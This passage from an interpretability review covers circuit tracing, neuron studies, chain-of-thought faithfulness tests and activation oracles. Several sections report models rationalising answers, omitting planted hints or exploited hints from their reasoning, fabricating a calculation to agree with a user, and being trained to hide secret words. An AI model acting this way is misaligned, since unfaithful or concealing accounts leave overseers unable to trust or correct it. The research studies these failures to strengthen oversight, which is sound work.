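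After identifying the channels, the researchers read the network's weights to work out how it builds a plan. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which travel back along a bad route and erase it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers tested this account by multiplying the route-extending connections by 1.4, which should help the agent hold longer routes. The agent, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, then solved a forty-by-forty level.

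The agent's path channels don't record the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target after fewer updates. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The mechanism would have been hard to guess from the agent's play. Its training penalised every step, so a spectator who saw it take short routes would naturally say that it compares the lengths and picks the shorter. A rationale generator trained on human players would probably produce "I went this way because it was shorter", which is a good reason for the move but describes a comparison that the agent never makes.

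Sokoban suits this kind of work unusually well because the network's activations have the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for information about each square. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately, but all had the same design.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models have no such layout. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. For every token, each layer computes an activation that can be thousands of numbers long. Nobody can list in advance all the concepts an activation might represent, so training a probe for each one is not enough.

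According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that each neuron takes part in many features. If this is right, researchers have to separate the features before they can read them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to do this by rebuilding an activation from a few active features at a time. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ. In a common version, training minimises

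L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, none of which can be negative. With λ = 0.1, a perfect copy that uses ten features at strength 1 has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. A rougher copy with a squared error of 0.4 that uses only three such features has a loss of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so training pushes towards the rougher copy.

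The formula rewards accuracy and sparsity but not readability, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique of a newer method that turns activations into text. A person or another model has to assign any meaning afterwards, by examining the passages in which a feature is most active and proposing a name. The usual test is whether the name predicts where else the feature will be active. A name can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies the feature's real role, and it may then fail on different data.

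Standard scores for autoencoders often can't show whether a feature reflects something the network learned, because autoencoders can also find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. Randomisation tests revealed a similar problem with some saliency maps.

The rebuilt activations also leave out information that is evidently important to the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activation at just one layer with a version rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time would usually make a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

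### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder can identify the features present at one layer, but it can't show how they lead to an answer. To show this, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a replacement model, which substitutes trained components that people can interpret for parts of the original network.

A language model's layers contain two kinds of part. Attention moves information from one token to another, while blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention and substitutes a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. The transcoder takes in what enters each MLP and uses sparse features to predict what comes out. A feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. Where a sparse autoencoder copies an activation, a transcoder imitates a step of the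 computation. Its loss is

L = Σ_l ‖m_l − m̂_l‖² + a penalty for active features,

where m_l is the true output of the MLP in layer l and m̂_l is the transcoder's prediction.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. To make one, the researchers run the prompt through the model and record which features are active. They hold the attention fixed as it was in the original model, which makes the direct effects between features simple to calculate. The contribution of one feature s to another feature t is

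A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s → t) is the total weight of the connections between them. If s has a strength of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t. The researchers then remove the minor contributions, name the remaining features and group similar ones together. The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as separate items with no explanation attached.

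### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained the same intermediate step, with a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered.

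The researchers tested the two-step hypothesis by suppressing the Texas feature and putting in a feature for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the question still mentioned Dallas.

The prediction could easily have failed. The model might have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", with the Texas feature active only because Dallas tends to activate it. Replacing that feature would then have left the answer unchanged. If the feature had been mislabelled and responded to cowboys or to the South in general, there would have been no reason to expect the replacement to produce the capital of another state. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the change would probably have had some other effect or none. The two-step account predicted one particular word, which random damage to the activations would be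 very unlikely to produce.

A rationale generator would probably give the same two-step reason for "Austin" even if the model had memorised the answer. That plausible reason described a real step in the model's computation, at least for this prompt.

### The stand-in behind the graph

However, this kind of direct inspection also depends on a second model, because the graph describes the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld object that the graph explains the original model only if the transcoder is faithful to it, and that researchers judge faithfulness by whether the outputs match. As with the bank's surrogate, matching outputs don't show that the mechanisms match, so the readable parts of the transcoder may not correspond to anything in the original.

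The transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP, while the surrogate had to reproduce only the final decisions. This requirement rules out many false accounts of the whole computation, but the transcoder can still give a false account of what happens within a single MLP.

Šekrst and Geld also give a partial reply to their own objection. The Texas and California features came from the transcoder, but the researchers made the change in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder misrepresented the original model, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. The check is therefore partly independent of the transcoder, but not fully, because the researchers chose what to change from the transcoder's list of features, so they would not test a step missing from that list.

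*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept. A successful intervention therefore shows what a particular change does at a particular strength, but is weaker evidence of what the direction means in ordinary use. Hewitt deliberately trained his directions to behave this way, so features found by other methods may not do this, but researchers would have to check.

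### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They mostly published successes, so the Dallas example shows what the method can do but is not a typical result.

Even a successful graph covers only a fraction of the computation. It omits how the model computed which tokens to attend to, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, and it leaves the transcoder's errors unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues found that a smaller test model's replacement, without corrections for those errors, predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, which is low fidelity for a surrogate. The graphs for single prompts add the errors back in, which makes the output match the original's without explaining how the model produced it.

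When Anthropic announced the work, it estimated that each prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even if the prompt is only tens of words long. Šekrst and Geld consider this the main obstacle to using the method widely, since people use a commercial model billions of times a day. A graph also applies only to the prompt it was made for, whereas the connections that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban agent are the same in every level.

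### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers adopted trained stand-ins for neurons, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Several publications from 2026 dispute that view of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used this result to trace circuits, the chains of components behind an output, directly through the neurons.

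Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition in image networks. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks he misread it. In one well-known circuit, a feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs, apparently to be stored for later use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1's last layer mainly on the network's design and on weak tools. With newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

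He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and he counts the two sides separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started judged only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one concept and grew to cover neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. These cut-offs could change the 90% figure considerably, but they are unlikely to account for the whole change since 2023.

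Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest another reason why neurons looked harder to interpret than they are. Earlier studies mostly asked what makes a neuron active, while Shone and Dunlap also examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

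In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept the same meaning. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

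Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict what the neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random passages. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

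### What readable neurons would change

If these findings hold, researchers could repeat the Dallas experiment without a transcoder. They would look for neurons in Claude itself that respond to Texas, switch them off and activate those for California. The components in the graph would then be parts of the original model, which would remove the difficulty that Šekrst and Geld describe, at least for the MLPs. Researchers would also not have to train a stand-in for every new model.

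Someone would still have to name the neurons. AI agents did this in the Goodfire study, so the descriptions still came from a second model. That model's mistakes are easier to catch, because a researcher can test each description on the neuron it describes. Even a correctly named neuron can be irrelevant to a particular answer, so researchers would still need to intervene on it to check whether it affects the answer.

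The number of neurons is a more serious problem. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model to zero, and its loss, the measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this result comes from a single model, which still kept 320 neurons in each layer for every token. The pseudonymous post measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold.

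A graph of a large model's neurons could therefore be too big for a person to read even if every part of it were readable, like VIPER's larger decision trees. Someone would have to summarise it, and a summary can leave out the neurons that mattered. The post's figures are for the number of neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, but a single answer may depend on far fewer.

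Results on practical tasks are mixed. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models and used them without further training. The neurons changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained methods may therefore remain useful for detection even if researchers no longer need them to find readable components.

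Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on commercial models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

Anthropic has moved away from trying to break a whole network down into readable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that its interpretability team now concentrates on uses that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of how it reached its answer.

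## Checking a language model's own account against its internals

A language model asked why it gave an answer can produce a rationalisation without a second model. It seems better placed to explain the answer than a rationale generator, which never receives the policy's activations. The language model's attention can draw on its own activations from earlier in the conversation, but its training does little to encourage using them to explain its answers.

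### Where the explanation comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it by people. For a text made of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the text is a pupil's explanation of a sum, the model lowers its loss by giving the pupil's words a high probability. The formula doesn't refer to how the model itself adds. Two models that add in different ways therefore have the same target, just as the two frogs got the same sentence about the car.

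Companies then train the model further, partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. People who rate an explanation can't see the model's activations, so they reward explanations that sound plausible. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, from which a model can learn to write as if it were examining its own thoughts, whether or not it is.

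### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of such a rationalisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 36 + 59 and it answered 95. They then used an attribution graph to see how it had done the sum. The graph contained paths that ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
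- Another path worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school.

| Part of the sum | The model's account | The attribution graph |
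|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 5 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No such step |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 |

The account is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the graph shows no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Checking the account's arithmetic would not have revealed this mismatch, since every step is correct.

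An intervention supports the researchers' reading of the last-digit path. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

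The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step in the part of the computation it doesn't cover. The researchers traced how the model produced "95" but not how it produced the account of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes, which fits the result but remains a hypothesis. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want a method they can follow, and the school method is a good answer to that. A single example also can't show how often a model's account differs from its computation.

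### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can test many more explanations by planting a cause themselves, as in the stocking experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

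In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this test to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and examined the models' chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. The biasing features changed the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention those features. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the models generally rationalised the biased answers.

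Companies have since trained reasoning models to write much longer chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic used six types of hint to test whether two of these models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When Anthropic trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

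Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those where the hint only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint. Young also scored the cases by searching for key phrases and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

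| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
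| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's figures for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its score.

The averages are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The two scoring methods also give widely different results. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A rate from a hint test therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the rule for scoring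 it.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the models are suppressing the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, so some of the omissions may just be brevity.

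*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moves the hint from the question into the model's own chain of thought. The researchers inserted a passage telling the model to omit an item that belonged in its answer, such as Einstein, and giving a reason. In one version the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and in another it was hatred of human beings. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The influence was an ordinary written sentence, so poor access to activations is unlikely to be the only reason models omit causes from their explanations.

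### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Suppose a model answers B to a question, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. Its chain of thought points out a flaw in B and never mentions the professor. The switch shows that the professor's opinion was a cause of the answer, so the explanation is incomplete. It doesn't show whether the flaw in B was also a cause. The stated reason is true if the opinion led the model to examine B more closely and find the flaw, which then decided the answer, but false if the opinion settled the answer regardless of the flaw.

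Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse these possibilities. They gave three small models three types of hint and, like earlier researchers, found that when the models switched their answers, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots, kept the hint in the prompt and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain must have been contributing to it, even though it left out the hint. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one.

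They also tested whether a model that leaves out a hint once would mention it on another attempt. They sampled up to 128 responses to each question and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of responses that follow the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If one response in four does, the chance is 1/4 for a single response and 1 − 3/6 = 1/2 for two.

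When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 0.9 with 16 responses from Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions happen because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. That is convincing for Gemma's results with the professor hint. But when the hint was in the metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, extra responses barely raised the chance, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain those omissions. Most users also read only one response. An incomplete explanation can mislead as badly as a false one, for instance if a bank considers both income and postcode but tells an applicant only about income.

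Direct inspection can sometimes show that a step in a model's stated reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The prompt said the user had worked this out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but its chain of thought gave 0.8 and then reached 4. The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's number, the chain of thought arrived at the new one instead. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever number the user suggested.

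### Noticing a planted concept

A model's statements about itself may still sometimes depend on its activations. Lindsey tested for this by inserting a concept into the activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

To get the activations for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activation for other words:

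v = h_bread − h_average.

He then added a multiple of v to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before the concept's word had appeared in its response, and then named the right concept. Otherwise the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time over 50 concepts. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes", but it did not do so for unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The other was that the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it mention the injected concept. Lindsey changed the prompt to let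 the model write about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was 18%, almost the same as before.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The ability was strongest when the models were in the assistant role they had been trained for. Lindsey, too, found that models with only next-token training did no better than their false alarms would predict, so the ability seems to depend on later training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The text was the same with or without the injection, yet under some prompts the models' responses carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which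 one.

Even successful reports include details that the experiment can't verify. When the concept "constellations" was injected into Opus 4.1, the model correctly named it but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly. Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulations, false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on its activations and still be false. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that response, the model accepted the word as intentional. This answer drew on the earlier activations but was false, because the researchers had chosen the word.

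Detecting that a concept is active is also much simpler than explaining an answer. To explain its answer to 36 + 59, Claude would have to report how several features combined, and these experiments did not test whether it can.

### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's explanations reflect its computation, researchers can try to train for this directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and trained language models to state the results. They also tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning it can learn to explain itself more accurately than another model can explain it.

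In one task, they took an activation from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and put it into the same place in "Paris is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explaining model had to predict what would happen to the answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right when the model being explained was Qwen3-8B.

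| Explaining model | Swapped activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although about half of the answers did change. Training greatly improved its predictions, and it learned to explain itself better than Llama did.

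This is good evidence of an advantage, but the advantage may not come from introspection. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen3-8B can answer the question again, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would choose. A third task, describing what activates a given direction in a model's activations, suggests another explanation. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted the real pattern of activity, with 100 as a perfect score. On whole activations from Llama-3.1-8B, that model's descriptions scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B's scored 21.1. But those from Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with similar activations, scored 49.3. The advantage apparently came from having activations in a similar format rather than from being the same model.

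The advantage is still useful in practice. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing its own sparse-autoencoder features. With the same share, Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behaviour.

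The models improved, including on planted hints, which the training had not included. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the conversation, also did about as well as the trained models. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the models had shown no self-knowledge, since an outsider could do as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at predicting another model's.

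Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what users want. A large Qwen model's accuracy in attributing its answer to a planted hint rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. When the causes of behaviour had not been planted, the explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong ones because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Li and colleagues recommend always checking a model's account of itself against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model, when the stakes are high.

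## Training a second model to put activations into words

When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation may not draw on the activations that produced the answer. Researchers can solve that part of the problem by copying the activations into a second model, which writes the explanation. The second model could in principle tell the two frogs apart, because their activations should differ even when the frogs make the same move.

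How much to trust the newer methods depends on what their training rewards. The same was true of the generator that described birds, which also received activations.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle began as a copy of the model it would examine. This probably helps, because Li and colleagues found that models describe activations best when the activations' format is close to that of their own.

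To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model (the one under examination) on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The oracle gets a separate prompt, which gives the number of the layer, a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Just after the oracle's second layer, the researcher changes its activation at each placeholder to

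h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its size. The oracle never receives the target model's prompt.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a system prompt, the background instructions that set how a chatbot behaves, such as what tone the assistant takes.
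- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones.

The researchers could get every correct answer used in training from a text, and none of these answers describes a computation. An oracle learns which facts about a text tend to go with an activation. If it gives a reason for the target model's behaviour, it is giving a kind of answer that was never checked during training.

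An oracle might also do well on such questions just by recovering the target model's prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on secrets that the prompt did not state in readable form. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining activations. In another test, models followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

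A third test used models trained to give bad advice in one area, such as finance. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after that training, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, where 2 meant identifying the area of the bad advice. A higher score may not have been possible, because most of the models behaved normally outside that area. A specialised method that needed tuning for each task had the same average score.

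The oracles did less well at recovering facts about invented people. The target models had learned these people's tastes and nationalities from biographies, but the prompt contained only a name. The oracles gave the right answer about 14% of the time on the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and that their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

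### Separating an oracle's knowledge from its guesses

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 questions for each method. The separation score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

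| Source of the confidence figure | Right answers | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of 20 repeated answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each word on a list of 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The number that an oracle writes is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring the candidate words directly works far better and also produces more right answers. When the oracles answered freely, their wrong answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of those cases, scoring the candidates found the right word, so an oracle can have information that its written answer leaves out.

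Having a list that contains the answer is an unusual advantage for an auditor, though. When the objective is unknown and there is no such list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree.

### The word an oracle learned not to say

An oracle can also develop a blind spot for exactly what it should find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. An oracle that had trained on the "leaf" model might seem the best choice for discovering "leaf", but it was the worst. The clearest results came from models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful clues:

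| Oracle's training | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| On the original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| On a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| On a model hiding the same word | 35% |

With models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

A simple probe could still identify the hidden word inside the oracle. When the researchers undid the changes that training had made to a group of the oracle's middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers again. In another experiment, one model hid both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

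The oracle probably learned to ignore the hidden word because the word left a trace in activations throughout training but was almost never the right answer to a question. Bersia and Gaintseva used one small model and five words, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Even so, an auditor shouldn't take an oracle's failure to mention something as good evidence that the target model has no hidden knowledge.

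### Turning an activation into text and back

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording the question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When one oracle was asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

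An alternative, the natural language autoencoder, consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. It needs neither a question nor a set of correct answers. Both parts begin as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the passages and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

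Training minimises

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text, R(z) is the rebuilt activation, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Say that always outputting the average gives a mean squared error of 0.8. If the texts bring the error down to 0.52, the FVE is 1 − 0.52/0.8 = 0.35. If they bring it down to 0.24, the FVE is 0.7.

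Training has two stages. The first is a warm start on summaries, needed because an untrained verbaliser has never received a later layer's activation in place of a token and so writes nonsense. The researchers cut off texts at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 received the same texts and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict what came next. The verbaliser then learned to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this point the verbaliser is much like a rationale generator with a better input, since it imitates another model's guesses.

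The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and texts with a smaller reconstruction error, ‖h − R(z)‖², get a higher reward. The reconstructor trains on these texts at the same time. For three Claude models, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

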